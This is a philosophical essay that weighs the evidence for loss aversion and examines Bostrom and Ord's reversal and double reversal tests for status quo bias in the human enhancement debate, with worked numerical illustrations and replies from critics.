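Yechiam has argued against loss aversion for years, which may be a reason to discount his result somewhat, but independent evidence supports his concern about unequal gains and losses. Many experiments offer gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20. A loss of $15 is then among the worst on offer, while a gain of $15 is unremarkable, so people who judge amounts by comparison will look loss averse. Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion with ranges like these, but not when gains and losses covered the same range. Averaging hundreds of studies doesn't remove a distortion that many of them share, and Brown and colleagues did not include the difference in ranges when they compared study designs.

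Selective publication matters less than the format of the bets. Brown and colleagues estimate that unpublished papers report a λ about 0.27 lower than published ones, which would put it at roughly 1.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. People in typical experiments with bets probably behave as if their λ were between 1.3 and 2. Some of this loss aversion, perhaps a large part, probably comes from how the experimenters set up the bets.

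### Small stakes, large stakes and inertia

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave the problems from the 1979 prospect theory paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original pattern for 94% of the items, though often in a weaker form. These results can confirm that people treat gains and losses differently, but they aren't evidence of loss aversion. Each problem asks people to choose between gains or between losses, and none offers a bet that could bring either a gain or a loss, so λ cancels out, as it does in the disease problem.

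Kellen Mrkva and colleagues (2020) tested loss aversion in five samples totaling more than 17,000 people. They found it weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing, and concluded that it is real but varies. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) repeated the procedure and, according to a summary in an online atlas of replications (FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*), got the same results with the original bets. In five further studies with 2,001 participants, they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

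If loss aversion appears only when the stakes are high, this may be because large losses do more harm than equal gains do good. Someone who loses a month's rent can lose her home, but winning the same sum usually doesn't improve her life as much. If she refuses that bet, she may be right about what the money is worth to her. Small bets test loss aversion better because losing $6 has no such consequences, but the evidence for it is weakest when bets are small.

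This doesn't help the conservative much, since the destruction of *David* would be a large loss. A critic can accept Zeif and Yechiam's results and still say that people overweight losses of that size. But she then has to rely on evidence from large losses of money, where it is hard to tell whether people fear the loss too much or judge its consequences accurately.

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018) argue more broadly that researchers have treated loss aversion as a general law, when losses can count for more than gains, the same or less. They also think that much of the evidence reflects inertia, a tendency to leave things alone unless there is a clear reason to change them. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins (2019) reviews the evidence and agrees that inertia could explain both the endowment effect and status quo bias. He thinks risky bets may provide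 better evidence of loss aversion, but that the effect depends on conditions, including whether the stakes are large enough to matter.

A person with a λ of 2 should refuse to replace a statue worth 100 with one worth 150. Someone who is merely inert should accept, because a statue half as good again is a clear reason to act. Inertia would therefore resemble a modest conservation premium more closely than strong loss aversion would, which makes it the more awkward explanation for Cohen. But inertia is a tendency to avoid acting, and a reader who judges that Michelangelo should spare *David* does not have to act either way. A critic would need to show that inertia also affects people's judgements about what others should do.

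### Ownership without loss

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explained the mug results by loss aversion, and their explanation became the standard one, as Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened*, an account of the dispute, describes. But someone who sells a mug both owns it and stands to lose it, so the original experiments could not tell which of the two raises the price. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2009) separated them in *Bad Riddance or Good Rubbish?*

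In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, some buyers already owned a mug identical to the one for sale. A buyer who fails to get a second mug loses nothing, so loss aversion predicts that she will offer about as much as a buyer without a mug. But these buyers offered as much as the sellers demanded. In the second experiment, participants acted as brokers, buying or selling a mug for somebody else. Buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers set similar prices, and both set higher prices if they owned such a mug themselves. Morewedge and colleagues concluded that people value a thing more because they associate it with themselves, and that the prospect of losing it adds nothing.

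A matching pair of mugs could be worth more than two odd ones, which would explain the buyers' offers but not the brokers' prices, because a broker did not get to keep the mug. The ownership account also has difficulty with the experiment in which owning a pen made students reluctant to trade it but did not raise their rating of it. If ownership makes a thing more valuable by connecting it with the owner, one might expect the ratings to rise too. Defenders of the account can answer that a person may feel a thing is hers without finding it better looking.

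Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick (2012) proposed that both sides are trying to avoid a bad deal. Sellers don't want to accept less than the market price, and buyers don't want to pay more than the mug is worth to them. On this account, neither side needs to be attached to the mug or afraid of losing it. In a 2015 review with Colleen Giblin, Morewedge broadened his view, suggesting that owners and sellers pay more attention to a thing's good points, while buyers think more about what else they could do with the money. None of these accounts has displaced the others, and two experiments with mugs are too few to show that loss aversion never contributes.

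If Morewedge and colleagues are right that ownership explains the mug experiments, those experiments are poor evidence against the judgement that Michelangelo should spare *David*. Readers don't own *David*, and neither do most of the people who would mourn it, unless they feel that a famous work belongs to everyone. The ownership account applies much better to the bride and her dress. It could support her preference, because it attributes that preference to her relation to the dress, and Cohen bases personal value on such relations. But it could also cast doubt on her preference, since people apparently come to feel the same way about a mug they have owned for a few minutes.

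### What a smaller λ does to the debunking argument

The debunking argument requires a tendency that would make people keep the old statue whether or not they had a good reason to. A λ near 2 is easily enough, and even 1.07, the lowest estimate in the table, may be. If the old statue is worth 100 and the new one 105, a λ of 1.07 makes losing the old one count as 107, so the town refuses the replacement. A critic can't rely on this estimate, because it is statistically indistinguishable from 1, which would mean no loss aversion. But Cohen's examples involve replacements that are only slightly better, and even very weak loss aversion could explain refusing those.

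A low λ weakens loss aversion as an explanation of stronger resistance. If people would still refuse a statue worth 130, a λ of 1.07 explains only a small part of their reluctance, and the critic needs another cause for the rest, such as inertia, omission bias or the tendency to rate existing things as better. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students favoured the current option whatever the correct λ is, so the first premise of the debunking argument still holds. But the critic can no longer assume that a single well-measured mechanism is at work in every case.

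Variation between people also limits what the critic can infer from an average. If a minority of very loss-averse people pull the average up, a population with a mean λ of 2 contains many people who weigh gains and losses almost equally. Some of them may think the town should keep its statue, and loss aversion would not explain why. To debunk the judgement, she needs evidence about how loss-averse the people who make it are.

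That evidence is scarce. Brown and colleagues identified 185 studies in the 150 papers they reviewed. Of these, 154 used money as the reward, eight used consumer goods, and one concerned the environment. They left out studies of buying and selling prices because most of those studies were not designed to estimate λ. Their average of 1.955 therefore mainly measures how people treat bets with their own or imaginary money. Nobody has shown that people give losses the same weight when they judge, as bystanders, whether a sculptor may destroy one beautiful thing to make another.

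## How does the reversal test work?

Bostrom and Ord use the reversal test to look for status quo bias without first measuring loss aversion or any other cause of it. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would make the world worse, they ask her whether lowering it would make the world better. If she thinks lowering it would also be bad, she is treating the present value as better than the values on either side, and they ask her why.

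The test applies to a parameter, which is any quantity that could take many values along a scale, such as a speed limit or the average height of a population. It works like this:

1. Someone judges that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. She considers changing the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If she judges that this would also be bad overall, she has to explain why changing the parameter can't improve things.

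When people can't explain this, Bostrom and Ord write, "we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias".

Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, gives the example of a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. Someone who opposes both raising it to 70 and lowering it to 50 should be able to say what is good about 60. She may be able to, for instance if engineers tried several limits on that road and 60 worked best.

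### Cognitive enhancement

Bostrom and Ord devised the test for the debate about human enhancement. They imagine a medically safe and affordable way to raise people's intelligence, such as genetic engineering, and consider only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance. They leave open whether a moral rule might still forbid it. Critics have predicted that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, compete harder and invent worse weapons, and that enhanced people might oppress the unenhanced.

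Bostrom and Ord then ask whether it would be good to lower intelligence by an equally safe method. They expect most critics to say no. These critics believe that human intelligence, which could have been higher or lower, happens to be at a level where a small change either way would do harm.

The reversal test is especially awkward for critics who think intelligence is useful mainly for getting ahead of other people. One critic Bostrom and Ord quote asks what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everybody could go there. But if making everyone cleverer would benefit nobody, making everyone less clever by the same amount should harm nobody. A critic who thinks it would be a disaster if everyone suffered mild brain damage must believe that intelligence has benefits besides rank. It is then fair to ask why slightly more intelligence wouldn't increase those benefits.

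The test also works when only some people would get the enhancement. Suppose only the rich could afford it, and a critic objects that it would increase inequality. Bostrom and Ord ask whether slight brain damage to the rich would be an improvement. If the critic says no, she has to explain why the present ability of the rich strikes the right balance between equality and the benefits of intelligence.

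### Why a local optimum needs explaining

A local optimum is a value from which any small change makes things worse. Bostrom and Ord argue that when a parameter can take a wide range of values, very few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one.

Suppose a dial has 101 settings, numbered 0 to 100, and only three of them, 20, 55 and 90, are better than the settings next to them. If someone sets the dial at random, it has a 3/101 chance, or about 3%, of landing on one of these peaks. From any of the other 98 settings, one step in at least one direction would do no harm and usually some good. So a person who says that one step up and one step down would both be harmful is saying that the dial is on a peak. If she knows nothing about how the dial got there, she should think this very unlikely.

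The figure depends on the number of peaks. One peak would give about 1%, and an erratic parameter with 30 peaks would give about 30%. Bostrom and Ord assume there will usually be only a few. That is reasonable for something like average intelligence, where successive small increases probably have similar effects.

A local optimum need not be the best setting overall. If 90 is by far the best of the three peaks, someone at 20 can oppose small changes in both directions and still admit that things could be much better. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, took a similar position in a report that discussed life extension. It worried about much longer lives but didn't favour shorter ones, and it denied that the present average life span was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the Council thinks a longer and a shorter maximum life span would both be worse,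 it needs to argue for that. Denying that the present average is ideal doesn't explain why a change in either direction would be worse.

The 3% applies only to a random draw, and many parameters reached their present values in some other way. Suppose someone starts from a random setting, moves the dial one step whenever that improves things, and stops when neither direction would. She always ends on a peak, even if she doesn't know where the peaks are. Natural selection works roughly like this, and so does a government that keeps adjusting a tax rate after seeing the effect of the last change. If the dial is equally likely to have been set this way or at random, the chance that it is on a peak is about 51%.

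The process also has to be guided by what matters. If the police adjust a speed limit to collect as much as possible in fines, they may settle on a limit that is nowhere near a peak for safety. A defender of the present value needs to know what the process was improving, and whether circumstances have changed since.

This may explain why, as Bostrom and Ord noticed, their test sometimes seems to change fewer minds about economic policy than about human modification. They suggest that people have more experience thinking about changes in economic policy, and so have less status quo bias about it. Another possibility is that governments have already adjusted many economic parameters, so more of the people who defend the present values are right.

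### Four answers to the test

Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that a critic of enhancement might give, and argue that none of them succeeds for intelligence.

**Evolutionary adaptation.** The critic may say that evolution has already found the best value. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size, because natural selection would have removed a worse ratio. They give four reasons why it doesn't carry over to intelligence:

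- People now live in a different environment. A taste for sugar helped when food was scarce and now contributes to obesity, while reading and abstract reasoning matter far more than they did on the savanna.
- Some old costs have shrunk. A larger brain uses more energy and a larger head makes birth harder, but food is now easy to get and surgeons can perform caesareans.
- Evolution may have missed a good design, especially one that requires several mutations at once and is a handicap until it is complete.
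- Natural selection favours traits that help people pass on their genes. These can include cruelty and cheating, whereas the critic is talking about good consequences.

The last reason is the strongest, because it would apply even if nothing had changed since the Stone Age. In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue that evolution, which isn't guided by our values, is unlikely to have produced the best levels of intelligence or brain chemicals, even if those levels aren't simply random. They add that even if some level of a trait were ideal, many people would be above or below it, so a critic who appeals to an evolved optimum has given a reason to change those people.

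Kahane and Savulescu's main example concerns serotonin, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. In one experiment, people who took citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. John Harris, who usually defends enhancement, argued with Sarah Chan that the drug made moral judgement worse. Kahane and Savulescu answer that if raising serotonin makes moral judgement worse, we have a reason to lower it, which researchers already know how to do. Harris could reply that he objects to any use of drugs to influence moral judgement, but then his objection would no longer be based on how serotonin changes people's answers.

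**Transition costs.** A critic can concede that another value of the parameter would be better but argue that the change would be too expensive or disruptive. A country might keep its old units of measurement for this reason. If people became more intelligent, schools might have to redesign their curricula, legislators might want to rewrite tax codes, and some parents might struggle to bring up children much cleverer than they are. Bostrom and Ord answer that these problems arise only once, whereas the benefits are permanent. Schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and many clever children already have less clever parents.

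If a change has a one-off cost of 50 and a benefit of 2 a year, the benefits equal the cost after 25 years. If the benefit is only 0.1 a year, that takes 500 years. So where a small change would cost nearly as much to introduce as a large one, transition costs count mainly against small changes. Bostrom and Ord admit that nobody can add up all the costs and benefits of enhancement, and that status quo bias could affect people's guesses. This is one reason they also propose a double reversal test.

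**Risk.** A critic may suspect that the present level isn't optimal but worry that a change would turn out badly. Bostrom and Ord agree that this can justify leaving things alone, depending on the stakes. But uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo. An even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30 has an expected result of −10, but if the gain and loss are swapped, the expected result is +10. They also point out that cleverer people might be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters, so refusing enhancement carries risks too.

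Bostrom and Ord illustrate the possible gains with a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or modern medicine, which shows that benefits can be hard to imagine in advance. But Bostrom and Ord chose this example because it turned out well, so it isn't evidence of how often large changes do. The critic's answer is strongest here, because her estimate of the risks could be right even if she can't defend it in detail.

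On a person-affecting view of ethics, people should aim to benefit those who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. Creating cleverer people instead of less clever ones may then benefit nobody, since the less clever ones would never have existed. Bostrom and Ord reply that people already alive could benefit from a more capable younger generation, which might produce more wealth and cure more diseases. They also note that hardly anyone would select embryos with disorders that cause severe mental disability, and ask why the reasons against doing so don't also favour selecting for higher intelligence.

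Bostrom and Ord think the case is simpler for people who already exist. Practically everyone agrees that it would be foolish to eat lead paint and become a little less intelligent, so becoming a little more intelligent should be good for us unless our present level is ideal. A huge enhancement is harder to defend, because it might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person she was. They compare this to growing up, which also transforms people, though nobody thinks it is bad for children. The comparison is imperfect, since an adult may have projects and relationships that she would lose.

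### Positions that pass

Bostrom and Ord think that opposition to a change can pass the test. They imagine making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, so the change would cause trouble, with no obvious benefit if everyone grows by the same amount. Making everyone shorter would cause similar trouble. Someone who opposes both changes therefore has a good explanation, and there is no reason to suspect her of bias.

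The political philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", accepting traits they did not choose for their children. Bostrom and Ord ask whether parents should have even less influence over their children than they do now, and note that Sandel seems to think so. If so, he isn't defending the present amount of parental control, and his view may pass the test.

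In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord mention a third case, which concerns equality. If someone has the average level of welfare, making her better or worse off creates inequality between her and others. Her present position is therefore a local optimum for equality. A change need not be bad overall, though, since equality is only one of the things that matter.

They also warn that the test becomes less decisive when the proposed change is very large. Suppose the dial is at 50 and has three peaks scattered at random along it. Someone who thinks that 49 and 51 would both be worse must think that 50 is a peak, and the chance of that is about 3%. If she thinks that 40 and 60 would both be worse, she need only think that there is a peak somewhere from 41 to 59, and the chance of that is nearly a half.

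A critic can reasonably oppose both brain damage and turning everyone into a genius, and she may still think that a modest increase in intelligence would be good. The reversal test is a stronger challenge to someone who also opposes the modest increase. Kahane and Savulescu think the debate has neglected this kind of change, and they expect enhancement within the normal human range to arrive long before anything more radical.

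### Who owes an explanation?

Some critics think Bostrom and Ord demand an explanation from the wrong side of the debate. *Limits to human enhancement* objects that the charge of status quo bias "turns the question on its head", because whoever claims that a change would be an improvement should show that it would. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) compares the test to a tactic of creationists, who say that schools should teach their doctrine unless biologists can offer absolute proof of evolution.

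Advocates of enhancement still have to give evidence when they use the test. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the burden shifts only once they have offered some reason for the change and still meet resistance. It also shifts only to people who claim that changes in both directions would be bad, which excludes those who have no opinion or who say they have seen no good evidence for the benefits of enhancement. Nordmann's comparison would be fair if Bostrom and Ord demanded an explanation from everyone who declined to support enhancement. But many opponents predict that it would do harm, and they can reasonably be expected to defend that prediction.

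Steve Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify the burden it imposes. Their wording is inconsistent about this burden. In places, they want people to show that the present value is a local optimum. But they also accept appeals to transition costs or risk, which allow someone to oppose both changes while admitting that another value would be better. She therefore has to justify her opposition to both changes, and showing that the present value is a local optimum is only one way to do that.

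Clarke also argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way to meet the burden. Their list of four answers does seem incomplete, because it includes evolution but not deliberate adjustment, which is how a traffic engineer would explain a speed limit. Deliberate adjustment may be the best answer available for a parameter that people have tested and revised many times.

Finally, Clarke holds that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose. They say it applies in principle to any proposal to change a continuous parameter, but many choices don't involve one. Replacing an old statue with a better one, for example, has no obvious opposite, so anyone who wants to use the test against Cohen must first find a suitable parameter.

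### Can parameters change one at a time?

Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human beings are already at an optimum and endorsing enhancement. That is unfair, since the test also lets people reject an enhancement because of its transition costs or risks. His deeper objection is that a human being isn't a collection of parameters that we can optimise separately. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), an essay in the journal Voices in Bioethics, similarly argues that psychological, social and natural variables depend on each other, so examining one at a time may miss the value of the whole pattern.

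A small model shows how this could undermine the 3% argument. Suppose that a society's welfare equals its people's ability minus three times the mismatch between their ability and the difficulty of their work:

| Ability | Difficulty of work | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

Starting from 5 and 5, raising or lowering ability alone makes things worse, so ability is at a local optimum. This is to be expected if people have chosen work to suit their ability, and it would also be true at 4 and 4 or at 7 and 7. Local optima may therefore be common where parts of a society or a body have adjusted to each other, and a person who opposes changing one part in either direction may well be right. Average height is a similar case, since people build doors and cars to fit themselves.

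Still, the last row of the table has the highest welfare. The interdependence is a reason not to change ability alone, but also a reason to consider changing ability and work together. A critic who relies on Nordmann's point should be able to say roughly which other things would stop fitting, and why people couldn't adjust them. Otherwise the same point would count against any reform, including those Nordmann favours.

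### Is the test too economic?

Bostrom and Ord quoted an earlier article by Kean Birch as an example of opposition to enhancement. Birch replied in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008) that they bring the assumptions of market economics into ethics. He thinks they treat people as rational, self-interested choosers and look for technological solutions to problems with social causes. In his view, reducing inequality would do more for people's health than selling enhancements.

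This objection has little force against the test. Bostrom and Ord ask about consequences for society as a whole, and they suggest that public health services could provide enhancement at an affordable price. They also hardly assume that people are rational, since their paper is about a bias. Birch may be right that money for enhancement would do more good elsewhere, but a critic can argue this without claiming that higher intelligence would be bad.

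Birch also objects that the test treats an increase and a decrease as the same thing because both have bad outcomes. He says enhancement might threaten equality, while deliberately reducing people's abilities might threaten justice. But someone can use the test without thinking the two harms are alike, as long as she judges that each change would make things worse than they are now. Different harms on each side could explain why the best level of intelligence is somewhere in the middle, but they don't explain why it should be the present level.

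His point about loss aversion is more serious. Birch cites the economist Richard Layard's estimate that losses affect people's happiness twice as much as gains, and argues that anyone assessing a change has to take this into account. Suppose a higher speed limit would give half the drivers a gain of 10 each and the other half a loss of 10 each, and a lower limit would do the reverse. If losses hurt twice as much, either change brings a gain of 10 for every loss that feels like 20, so both make things worse. The present limit is then a local optimum, whatever it is, because people measure their losses from it. A conservation premium on existing things would make the present value of a parameter a local optimum in the same way.

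The rationale for the test assumes that the peaks stay where they are when the present value moves, but here they move too. Bostrom and Ord have a partial reply. They agree that people's reactions to a change are among its consequences, but they cite evidence that people overestimate how long such reactions last. If the pain of a loss fades while the benefits of the change continue, the present value will be a local optimum only in the short term. Layard's figure of 2 is also disputed, and with a smaller one, fewer changes would do more harm than good. So the critic can use this answer when a change would create many losers who stay unhappy, which seems less likely for a small rise in everyone's intelligence.

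Birch also accuses Bostrom and Ord of a status quo bias of their own, which he calls analytic. He says they think intelligence is good only because present society rewards it, and nobody knows what a future society will reward. This is a fair warning about long-range predictions. But some of the benefits Bostrom and Ord mention, such as curing diseases, don't depend on employers or universities preferring clever people, and it is hard to imagine a society where those benefits wouldn't matter.

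### Suspicion and proof

Passing the test doesn't show that someone is unbiased. Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on attitudes to new technology, and that an opposing "progress bias" may be just as strong. An enthusiast who wants more of every capacity always passes the reversal test, because she never opposes both an increase and a decrease. Sandel may pass because he would prefer less parental control, but nostalgia could lead him to that preference as easily as a good argument.

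Failing the test does not prove bias either, though Bostrom and Ord sometimes write as if it nearly does. They infer that if people change their judgement after taking the test, status quo bias had affected the earlier judgement. But being asked about brain damage may simply remind someone of what intelligence is good for. She would then have changed her mind because she had overlooked a benefit, which people with no attachment to the status quo can also do.

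People may also have good reasons that they can't express. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* argues that a tendency to resist change may have survived because it generally served people well, even if nobody can say why it is right in a particular case. This supports caution and slow change, as the essay concludes, more than it supports permanent opposition to every change. But it weakens the inference that people who can't explain their resistance to a change are biased.

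The more often unbiased people would also fail to explain their judgements, the less a critic's failure to do so suggests bias. Suppose we initially think a critic is equally likely to be biased or unbiased. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 90% of biased critics and 30% of unbiased ones would fail to give a good explanation. If she fails, the probability that she is biased rises from 50% to 75%. That makes her judgement suspect, but there is still a one in four chance that she has noticed something real and can't describe it.

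## What does the double reversal test add?

Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence can answer the single reversal test by pointing to the costs or risks of change, which nobody can measure well enough to prove her wrong. Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test partly for such cases. They describe a series of events that would leave people more intelligent unless somebody intervened, and ask whether anybody should.

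### The poisoned water

The original story has no numbers, but they make it easier to follow. Suppose people's average ability is 100 on some scale.

1. A hazardous chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other source of water, and it will cause mild brain damage that lowers ability to 95.
2. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently adds 5. People take it, and ability stays at 100.
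3. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. People's brains will gradually recover, but the effect of the therapy will remain, so ability will rise to 105.
4. To stay at 100, people would have to pour more poison into the water or undergo brain surgery.

Bostrom and Ord expect us to favour the therapy at step 2 and to find both options at step 4 absurd. They then compare the result with what would happen if people took the therapy today, without any poison:

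| Situation | Effect of poison | Effect of therapy | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison, no therapy | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Poison and therapy | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Poison gone, therapy still working | 0 | +5 | 105 |
| Therapy today, never any poison | 0 | +5 | 105 |

People's ability reaches 105 in both cases, whether the poison fades or they get the therapy today. So someone who thinks it good to let ability rise when the poison fades has, in Bostrom and Ord's words, a "strong prima facie case" for thinking that the therapy would be good today. To deny that, she needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

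They apply the same reasoning to the human life span. Suppose something in the environment threatened to shorten people's healthy lives, and doctors could offset it by slowing ageing. If the threat later faded, hardly anyone would want people to take up heavy smoking to keep their lives at the old length. The reasoning also holds if only the rich can afford an enhancement. If a poison threatened the rich and the enhancement protected them, few people would want them to inject themselves with a neurotoxin once the danger had passed, even though this would make society more equal.

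### Two meanings of "status quo"

The status quo can mean the current value of a parameter or whatever will happen if nobody acts. Usually these are the same. Today ability is 100, and it will stay near 100 if people leave it alone. In the story the two differ twice, because keeping ability at 100 requires the therapy when the poison arrives, and more poison or surgery when the poison fades.

A person who cared only about keeping ability at its current level would take the therapy and later stop the rise. A person who cared only about leaving things alone would refuse the therapy, let ability fall to 95, and later let it recover to 100. Taking the therapy and then letting ability rise fits neither attitude, and the simplest explanation for making both choices is that more ability is better.

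But someone could make the same two choices because she thinks we should prevent brain damage and never inflict it. She would take the therapy and refuse the poison, but that view gives her no reason to enhance healthy people. Bostrom and Ord concede that the distinction between acting and allowing may matter morally here. They reply that they are judging only the consequences, and that a decisive difference in consequences is very hard to find.

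The judgement at step 4 may also be biased, since letting ability rise requires no action. Suppose 105 is in fact worse than 100 by 1 point of value, and people add 3 points to whichever option involves doing nothing. Today they would prefer staying at 100 by 4 points. When the poison fades, they would prefer rising to 105 by 2 points. Anyone using the double test would then revise the first judgement, which was right, to match the second, which was wrong.

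But people don't always favour doing nothing. Bostrom and Ord return to the example of average height, where a change in either direction would have drawbacks and no obvious benefit. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, we might give people growth hormone. When the threat passed, we might stop the hormone or do something else to prevent average height from increasing. They admit this is unrealistic, because people have mostly grown taller through better nutrition, and preventing that improvement would do far more harm than good. Still, a person can consistently want to keep a parameter where it is at both stages, and the double reversal test then gives her no reason to change her mind.

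Stopping a hormone is much easier than poisoning a reservoir, so some of the absurdity at step 4 comes from the method of staying at 100. The story would be fairer if people could stay there by swallowing a free, painless pill that cancelled the therapy and did nothing else. Many people would probably still refuse the pill, but they would have to think about it.

### Does the story take care of the four answers?

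A critic can answer the single test by appealing to evolutionary adaptation, transition costs, risk or person-affecting ethics. Bostrom and Ord argue that the double test already accounts for all four. Someone who decides, all things considered, that people should let ability rise to 105 has already weighed these objections.

The double reversal test is convincing against the argument from evolutionary adaptation. If evolution had made an IQ of 100 the best level, 105 would be too high however people reached it, and anyone who believed this should want to stop the rise. The test is also convincing against the fear that cleverer people would invent worse weapons, for the same reason.

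The double reversal test is less convincing about the risks of the therapy itself. By the time the poison fades, people have lived with the therapy for many years and would have noticed most side effects, whereas people who took it today would be the first to do so. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by stipulating that the therapy is safe, so their conclusion doesn't apply to a real treatment until people have tested it for a long time.

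Person-affecting ethics also separates the therapy in the story from embryo selection, because it counts only people who will exist anyway. The therapy changes people who already exist, and stopping the rise in their intelligence would make them worse off. If parents instead choose between embryos, rejecting the one with genes for higher intelligence harms no child on this view. Someone who holds it can therefore accept a rise in existing people's intelligence and still see no reason to select embryos. The double reversal test addresses that person's objection to treating adults, which Bostrom and Ord already considered the easier case.

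A smaller difference is that people in the story would have had years to get used to the idea of the therapy, so they might feel less discomfort when it started to raise their ability above the old level. Bostrom and Ord think this effect is unlikely to be significant, and too small to justify opposing enhancement in any case.

The other difference is that enhancing healthy people might set a precedent for further enhancement. Bostrom and Ord answer that a critic would have to show both that direct enhancement makes further enhancement more likely and that this would be bad. They then imagine a series of disasters, each followed by a therapy and a recovery. If every round adds 5 points, ten rounds take people from 100 to 150. They ask at which round people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

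A critic could reply that people at 150 might no longer care about most of what people at 100 value, and that the rises should stop somewhere before then, even if she can't say at which round. That is reasonable, but she is now objecting to what life would be like at 150, and her objection would apply whether people got there through precedents or accidents.

### Weidemann's objection

In Ach and Weidemann's *Size Matters* (2009), a collection on the ethics of nanotechnology in biology and medicine, Christian Weidemann argues that the double reversal test can obscure the role of transition costs. He grants that the test is sometimes useful, but for many enhancements the practical question may be whether the benefits outweigh the costs of making the change.

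An example with invented figures shows how the story can hide those costs. Suppose that living at 105 has a long-term benefit of 10 over living at 100, that society would pay 12 to adjust its schools, laws and jobs, and that stopping a rise would do harm of 8:

| | Ability goes to 105 | Ability stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 |
| When the poison fades | 10 − 12 = −2 | −8 |

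Someone who refuses the therapy today and lets ability rise later is right both times if the burden of adjusting exceeds the benefit, but by less than the harm of stopping the rise. In that case she isn't biased and hasn't overlooked anything.

Bostrom and Ord's defenders can reply by adding the harmless pill, which reduces the 8 to 0. Anyone who still lets ability rise must think the benefit exceeds the cost of adjusting, so she can't use that cost as an argument against the therapy today. (Giving people the therapy still costs something, but they have stipulated that it is affordable.) They can also say that the example assumes an implausibly small benefit. Since the benefits of greater ability would last and most of the costs would not, it would be surprising if the costs were larger.

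The first reply fixes the test. The second is an estimate of costs and benefits, which is what Weidemann thinks people should be discussing. With the pill added, the double test can show that someone's estimates change with the story, but it can't show which estimates are right.

### What a conservative should say when the poison fades

Bostrom and Ord don't discuss evaluative conservatism, so applying their test to it goes beyond their paper. A conservative might oppose the therapy today to preserve something valuable that already exists, then accept the therapy when the poison arrives. What should she want when the poison fades?

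If a conservative values the present level of ability, she should want to stop the rise. Someone who values an old statue wants to protect it from frost as well as from sculptors, and a conservative who values an average score of 100 likewise has reason to protect it from natural causes as well as from doctors. Hardly anyone would want to stop the rise. It would also be an odd application of Cohen's principle, which concerns things with final value, because an average score doesn't seem to have final value.

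She is more likely to value a way of life. People with an ability of about 100 have developed games, jokes, novels and kinds of friendship that suit them, and some of these might not survive if everyone became cleverer. This way of life is a better candidate for conservation, but she can't use it as an objection only to the therapy, because a rise to 105 would change the games and novels just as much if it came from cleaner water.

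So she has some reason to stop the rise, though the harm of doing so may outweigh it. Suppose the old way of life has a conservation premium of 10, life at 105 would be better by 5, and adding poison would do harm of 20. Today she refuses the therapy, because the gain of 5 is less than the premium of 10. When the poison fades, stopping the rise would preserve the premium of 10 but forgo the gain of 5 and do harm of 20. She therefore lets ability rise, though she regrets what people lose.

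The pill would distinguish this conservative from someone who merely dislikes change through medicine. If it could harmlessly keep people at 100, she should favour it. If she refuses it, her objection to the therapy isn't really about preserving the current level of ability or way of life.

The objection may be about people trying to control too much. Cohen's third idea, that people should accept some things as given, could lead an objector to reject the therapy today and also to let the poison fade without interfering. She would then have to explain why she accepted the therapy in the first place, perhaps by distinguishing repairing damage from improving on what was there. That position is coherent, but it gives a reason against redesigning ourselves, not a reason to keep an existing thing because it is valuable.

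### Waking up in the experience machine

Like the single test, the double test needs a parameter, and a choice between two statues or two lives doesn't have one. But researchers can still switch which option people already have and see whether their preference switches too. Philosophers have done this with the experience machine, a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted without their knowing that these weren't real. He thought people would refuse to plug in, and that this showed they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

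The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people refuse because they don't want to give up the life they have had so far, real or not. He therefore told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been in the machine all along. The operators had connected them by mistake and now offered them a choice. They could go back to their real life, or stay in the machine and forget the conversation. Each group of 24 read a different account of the real life:

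| Real life | Stayed in the machine | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No description | 46% | 54% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

In another version, participants learned only that their real life was not at all like the one they had experienced, and 59% stayed.

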